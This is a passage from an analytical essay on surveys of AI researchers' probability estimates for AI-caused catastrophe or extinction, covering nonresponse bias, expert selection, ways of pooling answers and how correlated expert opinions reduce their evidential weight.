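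In 2024, AI Impacts gave nonrespondents a link where they could explain why they had declined. Only twelve out of tens of thousands did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent effects they expected from such research, such as drawing attention away from other problems to long-term risks. AI Impacts considers it unlikely that such people make up even a tenth of nonrespondents. If they did make up a tenth and would all have answered below 10%, and if the other nonrespondents resembled the respondents, the share answering 10% or more would fall from 51% to 46%.

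A nearly independent repetition of the survey gave a lower figure. Grace and colleagues report that in 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked authors from two of the same conferences about the same five outcomes of HLMI. Of the 2,652 people contacted, 524 (20%) took part, and their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. The AI Impacts median for this question was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so a temporary dip in concern in 2019 is an unlikely explanation. The difference could come from who answered each survey, but a few people choosing 1% or 2% instead of 5% can also easily shift a median this low.

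All this makes a very strong bias unlikely, since worried researchers would have to be three times as likely as others to reply for the true share to be a quarter instead of 51%. A factor of 1.5 is possible, and the tests couldn't have detected it. It is safe to say that a substantial minority of AI authors gives catastrophe at least a 10% chance, but the evidence doesn't justify trusting the sample enough to claim that half of them do, particularly as the detailed tests date from 2023. By December 2024 the response rate had fallen from 15% to about 10%, and more of the recipients would have known from news reports what the survey was likely to ask.

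### The dispute over a 4% response rate

Critics of the 2022 survey say that its figure for extinction rests on a response rate of 4%. They probably got that number by dividing the number of people who answered one question by the number invited to take the survey. Grace and colleagues had 738 respondents that year and a response rate of 17%, so they must have contacted about 4,300 people. Only 162 answered the loss-of-control version of the question, which had the median of 10%, and 162 is just under 4% of 4,300.

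AI Impacts replies that this confuses people who declined to answer a question with people who were never asked it. Each wording went to a random subset of respondents, who should resemble the rest. If a pollster reaches 1,000 people and asks half about taxes and half about schools, the response rate does not drop by half.

AI Impacts is right about this, and 4% is the wrong response rate to use for nonresponse bias. The critics' concern about sample size is reasonable, though. If the 2022 answers to the loss-of-control wording were as spread out as the 2023 answers to the general wording, their mean of 20.5% had a margin of sampling error of about ±3.5 percentage points. For the 1,321 answers to the general wording in 2023, the margin was a little over one point.

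The reply also needs a correction for 2022. Random assignment protects against bias only among people still taking the survey when the question appears, and AI Impacts puts the extinction questions near the end. In its defense, AI Impacts cites the 95% of respondents who finished in 2023. In 2022, only 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) finished, about 12% of the people contacted. If researchers who thought the topic overblown were more likely to quit early, the 2022 answers would be too high, and random assignment would not have prevented this. A fair estimate of the response rate for the 2022 extinction questions is therefore between 12% and 17%.

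Dropout and small samples hardly affect the 51%, because in 2024, 94% of the researchers in the analysis answered one of the extinction wordings. The concern with that figure is that nine in ten of the people invited didn't reply to the survey.

### Shares that measure concern or policy

A response rate of 4% does belong to a different survey, the one mentioned earlier in which about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main concern. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London published it in 2025. AI Impacts reports this response rate and says the organizers chose the survey population in a way that wasn't transparent and apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. AI Impacts is defending its own work, but a reader who distrusts the 51% because of the response rate should distrust the 3% more. By the formula above, the true share of researchers whose main concern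 is existential risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%.

The 3% wouldn't be comparable with the 51% even if everyone had responded, because a question about the main concern allows only one answer. If every researcher gave extinction a 20% chance but considered some other problem more pressing, nobody would have named extinction.

Conversely, someone who gives extinction only a 1% chance might name it as their main concern because so much is at stake. The share who name a risk first can therefore be higher or lower than the share who give it a 10% chance, and neither can be worked out from the other. The 3% does show that few respondents put existential risk first unprompted, which is relevant to claims that the subject dominates researchers' worries.

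A more recent result could be misread in the opposite way. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Digital Journal, November 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping development of the most capable AI systems. That share measures a policy preference. A researcher could favor a slowdown because of job losses or a 2% chance of extinction, while another who puts the chance of extinction at 20% could oppose a slowdown because it might let a less careful country take the lead.

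The result doesn't show a trend either, because the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues asked a different question. It asked researchers which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, not which policy they favored, and the answer options did not include stopping. Of those who answered, 35% chose slower progress and 39% chose faster. The rise from 35% to more than half may still reflect a real change in opinion.

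### Who counts as an expert

AI Impacts counts anyone with a recent paper at one of its chosen venues as an expert, and invites those whose addresses it can find. This rule is transparent and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the risks. But it includes doctoral students who have written one paper on image recognition, and leaves out economists, security specialists and laboratory staff who do not publish.

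Even within one survey, the result can depend on who counts as an expert. In the 2023 survey, 57.8% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome of HLMI at least a 5% chance. The figure was 62.3% among those with at least 100 citations and 48.0% among those who had worked in their field for 20 years or more. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority made little difference, which is fair for differences of this size. But because 48% is less than half, the median estimate among the longest-serving researchers is below 5%, compared with 5% among all respondents.

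Choosing people for their closeness to the risk has a larger effect, because it also favors people who are worried. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, published interviews in 2026 with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one in two. SMARTmania reports that Palisade calls the sample unrepresentative because it found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams were overrepresented. The interviews show that some well-informed people are very worried, but they don't show how common such people are.

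The members of the Harvard audience described earlier were not necessarily experts, and all of them had chosen to attend an event about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists this self-selection first among the likely reasons for their much higher estimates. AI Impacts tries to avoid such selection by keeping its invitation vague.

Some organizers deliberately broaden the definition of an expert. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, regularly surveys a fixed panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. For comparison, the institute asks the same questions of members of the public and of superforecasters, people chosen for their strong record of accurate forecasts.

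In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimate for two scenarios: slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks by 2030.

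| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 10% in the last row matches the median of the 2024 survey only by coincidence. The panel considered a catastrophe that could leave most of humanity alive, and it assumed rapid progress and a deadline of 2100. It also left out a permanent loss of human control without mass deaths, which AI Impacts includes. To get a figure that doesn't assume rapid progress, a reader has to weight each scenario by its probability, as with HLMI. If rapid progress had a 25% chance and the only alternative were the scenario with a median of 2%, an expert who gave the median answers would put the risk by 2100 at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%.

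Which group is most worried about AI depends on the kind of harm. When the same panel was asked how likely AI is to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. In an earlier forecasting tournament about extinction, however, superforecasters were far less worried than AI experts. A person who expects AI to cause serious accidents may still think that humanity would easily survive them, so a group's answer about one kind of harm is a poor guide to its answer about the other.

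The Delphi study described earlier, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), recruited a different set of experts, and its results are hard to reconcile with the panel's. Its experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, in the study's broad sense, within five years if nothing changed. With practical countermeasures, five still had a more than 10% chance.

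If the 18 risks were independent, the chance that at least one leads to such an outcome would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9^18 = 0.85). If they mostly described the same few disasters, it could be little more than 10%. The forecasting panel put the chance of its smaller event at about 16% by 2031, a quarter of its 62%. The two groups may disagree sharply or hardly at all, depending on how much the 18 risks overlap. Nobody can tell whether the choice of experts made a difference until both groups estimate the same event.

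### Does knowledge make researchers worry?

Perhaps the best experts are those who have thought hardest about the question. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had given it a lot or a great deal of thought gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had given it little or very little thought.

The much larger gap that Grace and colleagues also report for the outcome question can't be right. In one of their tables, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. A group in which 71% answer more than 10% must have a median above 10%, but the paper's next table puts this group's median at 5%. The percentages also imply that about 1,000 people in these two groups answered more than 10%. Only about 1,030 people in the whole survey answered 10% or more, which would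 leave almost nobody who did so among the other 970 or so respondents. The gap between 9% and 5% doesn't have this problem and is the one to use.

One explanation for that gap is that people become more concerned as they learn more about the subject. The argument that advanced AI could escape human control takes some time to follow, and a researcher who works on something else may never have seen a careful version of it. On this view, the people who gave 5% would give a higher number if they studied the question, and a reader should trust the 9%.

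Concern may also lead people to acquire the knowledge. A researcher who finds the danger plausible has more reason to read about it than one who finds it absurd. The informed group would then be more worried even if reading changed nobody's mind, and there would be no extra reason to trust its 9%. Grace and colleagues mention this possibility and say it isn't clear how to interpret the result.

Some of their data suggest that worry alone doesn't explain who thinks about the subject. Those who had thought more about it also gave a higher probability to an extremely good outcome, with a median of 15% against 10%. Enthusiasts may be as drawn to the question as pessimists are, so the people who study it may be those who expect AI to change the world greatly. That would still be a form of selection, but it would raise estimates of very good outcomes as well as estimates of catastrophe.

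The same difficulty arises when comparing researchers by employer. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and the largest AI companies. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth in AI capabilities. Company researchers may know of results that outsiders haven't seen, or people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to join such companies. The study covers only 25 people, whom the interviewers selected, so it can't distinguish between these explanations or show how common either view is in the field.

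An experiment could test whether reading about the risk changes researchers' estimates of it. It would take researchers who had thought little about the risk and randomly assign half of them to spend several hours on the best arguments for and against it. If their estimates then rose above those of the other half, the reading would explain the difference, since chance decided who did it. A one-time survey can't provide this evidence, however many people reply.

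## Turning shares into one pooled probability

Each respondent to the 2024 survey gave a probability, but people most often repeat the share who answered 10% or more. Shares like this are usually consistent with a wide range of probabilities. Even someone who has every answer must choose how to average them, and for AI catastrophe that choice can change the result by a factor of three.

### From a yes/no share to a mean

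Suppose a fraction *s* of respondents expect a catastrophe and give it an average probability of *c*₁, while the others give it an average of *c*₀. The mean stated probability is then

*s* × *c*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *c*₀.

The ten respondents in the earlier example answered 1%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 30% and 90%. Only the one who answered 90% expects a catastrophe, and the other nine give it 12.2% on average. The mean of all ten answers is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 12.2%, or 20%, which is twice the 10% share who expect a catastrophe.

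The mean equals the share if those who expect a catastrophe are certain of it and everyone else rules it out (*c*₁ = 1 and *c*₀ = 0). Otherwise the two are equal only by coincidence, when the first group's doubts exactly offset the second group's worries. For example, if 10% of experts expect a catastrophe and give it a 70% probability on average, the others would have to average 3.3% for the mean to be 10%.

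If "expect" means giving a probability above 50%, we can infer little about the mean probability from knowing that 10% of experts expect a catastrophe. The mean could be as low as 5%, if those experts are barely above 50% and the rest are at zero, or as high as 55%, if those experts are certain and the rest are at 50%. For a share *s*, the bounds are *s*/2 and (1 + *s*)/2, which are always 50 percentage points apart. Even if no expert expected a catastrophe, the mean could be anything up to 50%. The Cybernews poll, in which 9.7% of researchers chose an extremely negative effect, constrains the mean even less, because a person choosing among several effects may pick one they consider less than 50% likely.

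AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that 9% of respondents to the 2022 outcome question gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 50%. The mean was 14% and the median 5%. The 9% contributed between 4.5 and 9 percentage points to the mean, depending on how far above 50% their answers were. The other respondents contributed the remaining 5 to 9.5 points, so they must have given the outcome an average probability of between 5.5% and 10.4%. Using 9% as the pooled probability would treat the most worried respondents as certain of the outcome and everyone else as giving it no chance. These two errors partly cancel, which is why 9% isn't further from 14%.

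The yes/no share can also change while the median stays the same. Between 2016 and 2022, the share of respondents who gave a probability of 50% or more rose from 3% to 9%, but the median was 5% both times.

### Bounds from threshold shares

Two or more threshold shares limit the mean more tightly than one. If we know only that 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, the mean could be from 5.1% to almost 56%. Adding the share who gave at least 25%, which Portfolio reports as 26%, divides the respondents into three groups.

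| Answer | Share of respondents | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 49% | 0% | just under 10% |
| From 10% to just under 25% | 25% | 10% | just under 25% |
| 25% or more | 26% | 25% | 100% |

The lowest possible mean is 0.25 × 10% + 0.26 × 25%, or 9%. The highest is 0.49 × 10% + 0.25 × 25% + 0.26 × 100%, or about 37%. These bounds hold however the answers are spread within each group.

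The mean answer equals the average of the threshold shares at all levels from 0% to 100%. A respondent who answers 30%, for example, counts toward the share at every level from 0% to 30%, which is 30% of the scale. The 51% is the share at one level near the bottom of the scale, where shares are high, so it is well above the average.

Knowing the shares at more thresholds narrows the range, but some thresholds help much more than others. The commentator Hanania gives the quartiles of the 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%, so about a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less. Adding this moves the bounds on the mean only to about 9% and 35%, because people who answer below 10% can't contribute much to the mean. The share who answered 50% or more would be more useful. If 12% of respondents did, for example, combining that with the two original shares would put the mean between 12% and 30%.

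### Fitting a curve on the log-odds scale

Getting a single figure instead of a range requires assuming a shape for the distribution of answers. A common choice is a normal distribution (bell curve) on the log-odds scale. This distribution has only two parameters, its center and its standard deviation, so two threshold shares determine it.

The log-odds of 10% are ln(1/9), or −2.197, and those of 25% are ln(1/3), or −1.099. In a normal distribution, the point with 51% of values above it is 0.025 standard deviations below the center, and the point with 26% above it is 0.643 standard deviations above the center. These points correspond to 10% and 25%, so the distance of 1.099 between their log-odds must equal 0.668 standard deviations, and the standard deviation is 1.64. The center is then −2.197 + 0.025 × 1.64, or −2.156. This converts to a probability of 10.4%, the median of the fitted curve.

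Finding the mean probability takes another step, because converting the average log-odds into a probability doesn't give the average probability. One can approximate the mean by taking a few points along the curve, converting each into a probability, and averaging those probabilities, weighted by the curve's height at each point.

| Standard deviations from center | Weight | Probability | Contribution to the mean, in percentage points |
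|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.44% | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| −2 | 5.40% | 0.4% | 0.02 |
| −1 | 24.20% | 2.2% | 0.53 |
| 0 | 39.89% | 10.4% | 4.14 |
| +1 | 24.20% | 37.5% | 9.07 |
| +2 | 5.40% | 75.6% | 4.08 |
| +3 | 0.44% | 94.1% | 0.42 |

The contributions add up to 18.3%, and a finer set of points gives the same result. The mean is well above the median because a person one standard deviation above the center raises the mean far more than a person one standard deviation below lowers it.

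Both results are close to the published mean of 18.2% and median of 10%. The match on the median is weaker evidence for the curve, because 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, which already puts the median close to 10%. The mean and the lower quartile are real tests, and the curve does badly on the lower quartile. It puts the lower quartile at 3.7%, compared with the 1% that Hanania reports, and puts only 7% of respondents at 1% or below. This error barely affects the mean, because the lowest quarter of the fitted answers contributes less than half a percentage point to it.

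The same method gives worse results for the outcome question in earlier years, for which AI Impacts has also published two shares and a mean.

| Survey and question | Shares used | Fitted mean | Published mean | Fitted median | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, outcome question | 48% at 10% or more, 9% at 50% or more | 17.3% | 14% | 9.3% | 5% |
| 2023, outcome question | 57.8% at 5% or more, 38% at 10% or more | 12.3% | 9% | 6.6% | 5% |
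| 2024, three wordings | 51% at 10% or more, 26% at 25% or more | 18.3% | 18.2% | 10.4% | 10% |

In both earlier cases, the fitted mean is more than three percentage points too high. So the near-perfect match for 2024 is partly luck, and a mean estimated from two shares alone will probably be off by a few points.

The fit assumes that answers vary smoothly, but people prefer round numbers. If everyone whose real estimate was 7.5% or more wrote at least 10%, and everyone at 22.5% or more wrote at least 25%, the fit should use 7.5% and 22.5% as its thresholds, which would give a median of 7.8% and a mean of 17.0% for 2024. The fit also assumes that the distribution is symmetric on the log-odds scale and that nobody answers exactly 0% or 100%.

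The mean depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. A cruder assumption, that the 2024 answers were spread evenly within each of the three groups, gives group averages of 5%, 17.5% and 62.5% and an overall mean of 23%. The log-odds curve comes closer because it puts most of the top group nearer to 25% than to 100%.

### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

Someone with the individual answers doesn't need a fitted curve but still has to choose how to combine them. Besides the mean and the median, the main candidate is the geometric mean of odds. To compute it, one converts each answer to log-odds, averages those and converts the result back to a probability. Statisticians call the ordinary mean a linear opinion pool. For a yes/no event, the geometric mean of odds is the same as a logarithmic opinion pool with equal weights. Christian Genest and James Zidek reviewed both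 kinds of pool in *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986), and Jaime Sevilla argued for the geometric mean of odds in *When Pooling Forecasts, Use the Geometric Mean of Odds* (2021).

The three methods respond very differently to extreme answers. The table shows how the ten respondents' pooled probability changes when one of them gives a different answer.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
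|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten | 20.0% | 15% | 11.6% |
| 1% changed to one in a million | 19.9% | 15% | 5.0% |
| 1% changed to 0% | 19.9% | 15% | 0% |
| 90% changed to 99.99% | 21.0% | 15% | 20.9% |
| 90% changed to 100% | 21.0% | 15% | 100% |

With the geometric mean of odds, a single answer of 0% makes the pooled probability 0%, whatever the other nine respondents say, and a single answer of 100% makes it 100%. If one person answers 0% and another 100%, the result is undefined. The arithmetic mean barely changes when one answer moves from 1% to one in a million, although that gap is larger on the log-odds scale than the gap between 1% and 90%.

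The usual argument for the mean is that it amounts to deferring to an expert drawn at random. Suppose a reader believes that one of the respondents has the right probability, has no idea which, and would adopt that person's number if they found out. The rules of probability then require the reader's own probability to be the mean of all the answers. This argument fits when the experts hold rival theories and only one can be right. It fits less well when each expert has a different part of the evidence, because the reader would then want to combine the experts' evidence rather than pick one expert. The combined probability may then need to be further from 50% than any of these averages.

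The median is useful because a few bad answers hardly move it. Some respondents will misread a question, enter the chance of survival instead of extinction, or answer 100% in protest. But the median is just as insensitive to serious extreme answers. If every respondent in the top quarter of the 2024 survey had learned something alarming and changed their answer to 99%, the median would still have been 10%.

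An advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether the experts' probabilities are pooled before or after they update on the same evidence. Suppose one expert gives catastrophe 10% and another gives it 50%, and both then see evidence that multiplies their odds by nine. Their probabilities rise to 50% and 90%. Pooling their original answers gives 25%, and multiplying those pooled odds by nine gives 75%, the same as pooling the two new answers. With the ordinary mean of the probabilities, the order matters. Pooling first gives 30%, which the evidence raises to 79%, but pooling the new answers gives 70%.

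This objection to the mean is weaker than it looks. If only one of the two experts has the right probability, the new evidence also helps identify which one. The second expert thought the observation more likely than the first did, by a ratio of 5 to 1.8, so a reader who defers to one of them at random should now give the second more weight. Weighting the new answers in that ratio gives 79%, which removes the inconsistency. The objection applies only to someone who goes back to equal weights after each piece of evidence. The median passes the same test whenever the number of respondents is odd, because multiplying everyone's odds by nine leaves the same person in the middle.

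Of the three methods, only the mean always gives probabilities that add up to 100% across all possible outcomes. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and each of three experts gives a different one 80% and the other two 10% each. The mean for every outcome is 33.3%, for a total of 100%. The median for every outcome is 10%, for a total of 30%, and the geometric means of odds total only 81%. AI Impacts could therefore add the 2022 means for "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" outcomes, 17% and 14%, to report that respondents gave an average probability of 31% to AI making the world markedly worse, but it couldn't validly have added the medians.

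Subtracting one median from another also fails. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, assuming rapid progress, the experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 15% for any cause and 10% for AI. The median for catastrophes not caused by AI need not be 5%. The institute avoided this problem when estimating AI's share of the total risk by calculating the ratio for each respondent and then taking the median, which was 67%.

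Another practical advantage of the mean is that it can be calculated for a combined group from the results of its parts. The 2024 mean of 18.2% covers three wordings, but the 2023 means were published separately for each wording, as 16.2%, 19.4% and 14.4%. Weighting them by the number of answers (1,321, 661 and 655) gives 16.6%, so the mean rose by 1.6 percentage points between the two surveys. Combining the three 2023 medians would require the individual answers.

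### How much the choice matters for the surveys

On some sets of answers the choice of method makes almost no difference, while on the surveys of researchers it makes a large one.

| Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023, general wording | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2024, three wordings | 10% | 18.2% |
| AI models, 2026, general wording | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| Harvard event audience, before the event | between 40% and 60% | 50.5% |

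The AI models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* gave similar answers, so their mean and median were nearly equal. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience's mean was close to the middle of the range containing the median. The researchers' mean was well above their median because of the long tail of high answers.

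Two surveys can therefore report different probabilities solely because they pool answers differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's headline figures are medians, while reports on the AI Impacts surveys often give means. A median of 5% in one group and a mean of 16% in another can come from identical answers, as the first row shows.

Nobody can calculate the geometric mean of odds for the 2023 answers without first changing some of them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that the answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. At least about one in twenty respondents must therefore have answered zero or a number that rounds to it, and at least one answered 100%.

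The usual remedy is to replace 0% with a small number and 100% with a number just below 100%, but the result then depends on the numbers chosen. If a twentieth of the answers are 0%, changing their substitute from 1% to 0.01% lowers the pooled odds by about a fifth, which turns a pooled probability of 5% into 4%. A respondent who typed 0% may have meant "less than half a percent" or "one in a billion", and the survey doesn't record which.

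The fitted curve for 2024 gives an idea of how much this could matter. On that curve, the geometric mean of odds equals the median, 10.4%, but the curve fits the lowest quarter of answers poorly. The next table replaces only those answers and keeps the rest of the curve.

| Answers in the lowest quarter | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 18.3% | 10.4% |
| All 1% | 18.1% | 9.6% |
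| All 0.1% | 17.8% | 5.6% |
| All 0.01% | 17.8% | 3.2% |
| All 0% | 17.8% | 0% |

Every row except the first is compatible with a lower quartile of about 1%, so we can't estimate the geometric mean of odds even roughly from the published quartiles. Someone who prefers this method needs the individual answers, and should say how they treated the zeros. A reader who has only the published results should quote the mean and the median together, which also shows how skewed the answers were.

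No single pooled figure shows how much the respondents disagreed. A mean of 16.2% could come from a thousand people who all answered 16.2%, or from a group in which about one in six was certain of catastrophe and the rest ruled it out. One way to measure the difference uses *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a yes/no event with probability *p*, which is zero when the outcome is certain and largest at 50%. When *p* is the pooled mean, this variance equals the average uncertainty in each person's answer, measured the same way, plus the variance between people's answers.

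For the 2023 researchers, the total is 0.162 × 0.838, or 0.136. Their answers had a standard deviation of 0.23, whose square is 0.053, so disagreement accounts for 39% of the total. For the AI models, whose answers had a standard deviation of 0.046, it accounts for about 2%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* splits the variation in its experts' forecasts in a similar way and attributes roughly half to disagreement, averaged over questions on many aspects of AI. Three quarters of the 2024 respondents gave 25% or less, so Hanania goes too far in concluding from the quartiles that the field can't agree on anything. But a reader who sees only "18%" can't tell that a quarter gave 1% or less.

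### A predicted share reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute has reported a share as a probability. When it presented the first results of its expert panel in November 2025, it wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030. But it had asked the panelists to read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and predict what percentage of the panel would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

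The post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objected that nobody can recover a probability from such a prediction alone. It compared this to an election forecast, where a candidate predicted to get 55% of the vote could well have an 80% or 90% chance of winning, rather than 55%.

The relation between the two numbers has the same form as the formula for the yes/no share. Let *q* be an expert's probability of rapid progress, *v*₁ the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and *v*₀ the share who would choose it anyway if it didn't. The share the expert should predict, on average, is

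*q* × *v*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *v*₀.

This equals *q* if the panel would be unanimous and correct in both cases, or if its errors happened to cancel. Otherwise an answer of 23% is compatible with quite different probabilities.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | Probability implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
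| 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

Even this assumes that the experts averaged over both possibilities. Some may have given the share they thought most likely. In the post's example, people are asked what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that an Icelandic volcano has erupted. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might answer 100%, while someone who thinks it is 49% likely might answer 0%.

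One of the white paper's authors defended the question in a reply, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the institute can count the panel's votes, so it can score the predictions and reward accurate ones. This is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't make the answers probabilities. The author agreed that the paper should describe the scenarios as the "best matching" ones, since a panelist who expected less progress than in the slow scenario would still have had to choose one of the three. By December 2, the institute had also changed the main claim to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

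The correction matters to anyone who weights the panel's later forecasts of catastrophe by the chance of rapid progress. The median forecasts for 2100 are 10% in the rapid scenario and 2% in the slow one. If the slow scenario is again the only alternative, a 23% chance of rapid progress gives a total of 3.8%, while the table's chances of 5% and 33% give 2.4% and 4.6%.

### From opinion to the world

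The institute's first wording turned a prediction about a panel into a probability of rapid progress. Using a pooled probability as the chance of catastrophe requires a similar step, even when the researchers reported every answer correctly. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are all calculated from the answers alone. If every respondent had doubled their estimate because of the same faulty argument, all three figures would be too high, and the answers would not reveal the mistake. The 18.2% describes what the respondents believed in December 2024. Using it as the probability of catastrophe also requires assumptions about how much separate evidence their beliefs rest on and how often such beliefs turn out to be right.

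## Allowing for experts who rely on the same evidence

A reader can treat each expert's opinion as a piece of evidence. If the experts are independent, this evidence adds up quickly, and a thousand opinions could settle almost any question. But AI researchers read many of the same papers, and a thousand people who rely on the same evidence may tell a reader little more than a handful of independent experts would.

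### Counting opinions as independent votes

Suppose *n* experts say whether they expect a catastrophe. Each says yes with probability *a* if one is coming and with probability *b* if none is. A yes then multiplies the reader's odds by *a*/*b*, and a no multiplies them by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*). If the experts are independent, these factors all multiply together, so after *k* yes votes and *n* − *k* no votes,

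posterior odds = prior odds × (a/b)^k × ((1 − a)/(1 − b))^(n − k).

The prior odds are the reader's odds before hearing the experts, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward.

Suppose *a* is 20%, *b* is 10%, and the reader starts with a probability of 10%, or odds of 1:9. Each yes doubles the odds and each no lowers them by a ninth. If 20 of 100 experts say yes, the odds become 1/9 × 2^20 × (8/9)^80, or about 9.4:1, a probability of 90%. The table gives the result for other shares and group sizes.

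| Share who say yes | 20 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.3% | almost 0% |
| 15% | 11% | 14% | 84% |
| 20% | 21% | 90% | almost 100% |

So even if the experts are independent, the share doesn't have to equal the probability. The two happen to be close in two cells, but the same shares give very different probabilities in other columns. With these values of *a* and *b*, the yes and no votes cancel out at a share of 14.5%. Adding experts moves the probability toward 100% if the share is above that point and toward 0% if it is below.

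The result also depends on *a* and *b*, which nobody can measure for AI catastrophe. To estimate them, we would need a record of how often experts said yes before catastrophes that happened and before catastrophes that didn't. If *a* were 12% instead of 20%, 20 yes votes out of 100 would raise the probability to 41%, not 90%.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published the best-known result about independent votes. If jurors vote independently and each has the same chance of being right, above 50%, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 100% as the jury grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased toward the truth. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority of a 101-person jury is right about 98% of the time.

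The theorem doesn't apply to the example above, where only 20% of experts say yes even when a catastrophe is coming. A large majority would say no in either case, so a majority vote would miss every catastrophe. Most researchers don't expect a catastrophe, but for the same reason the theorem can't be used to conclude that none will occur. The votes are still informative, because a reader who knows *a* and *b* can learn from whether the share saying yes is 20% or 10%.

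A small majority in a large jury can be strong evidence. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, calculated the probability that a majority is right once the votes are known. If jurors are equally reliable whichever answer is true, this probability depends on the prior, the jurors' reliability and the number of votes by which the majority wins, but not on the majority's percentage. A vote of 507 to 493 is then better evidence than a unanimous vote of 12 to 0, because the majority wins by 14 votes rather than 12.

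The same reasoning gives an absurd result when applied to the 2024 survey. If each answer of 10% or more counts as a vote for catastrophe, a share of 51% among 1,489 respondents is 759 votes to 730, a margin of 29. If researchers vote correctly 60% of the time, each vote in the margin multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the full margin multiplies them by 1.5^29, or about 128,000. A reader who started with a 10% probability of catastrophe would end at 99.99%. If 29 respondents had written 5% instead of 10%, the margin would have reversed, and the same reader would end at about one in a million.

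The calculation goes wrong partly because it treats the researchers' reliability as known. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, start with a range of possible reliabilities and use the votes themselves to narrow it. The size of the jury then matters as well as the margin, since a nearly even split among many jurors suggests that they are barely more reliable than chance. If a reader considers every reliability between 50% and 100% equally likely beforehand, a vote of 759 to 730 raises a prior of 10% to about 28%. This is far more reasonable than 99.99%, but the method still assumes that the researchers' errors are independent.

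### How many independent experts a survey is worth

Suppose each expert's estimate, in log-odds, differs from the right figure by an error with variance σ². Let *r* be the correlation between any two experts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The sum of *n* errors has a variance of *n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ², where the second term comes from the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average error:

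σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

For independent experts, it would be σ² divided by their number. The effective number of experts is the number of independent experts whose average would be just as accurate, so it equals

n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that when errors are normally distributed, a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. Survey statisticians use the same correction when people in a sample resemble one another, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces it to work by Leslie Kish in 1965.

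| Correlation *r* | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,489 experts | Upper limit, 1/*r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,489 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 94 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

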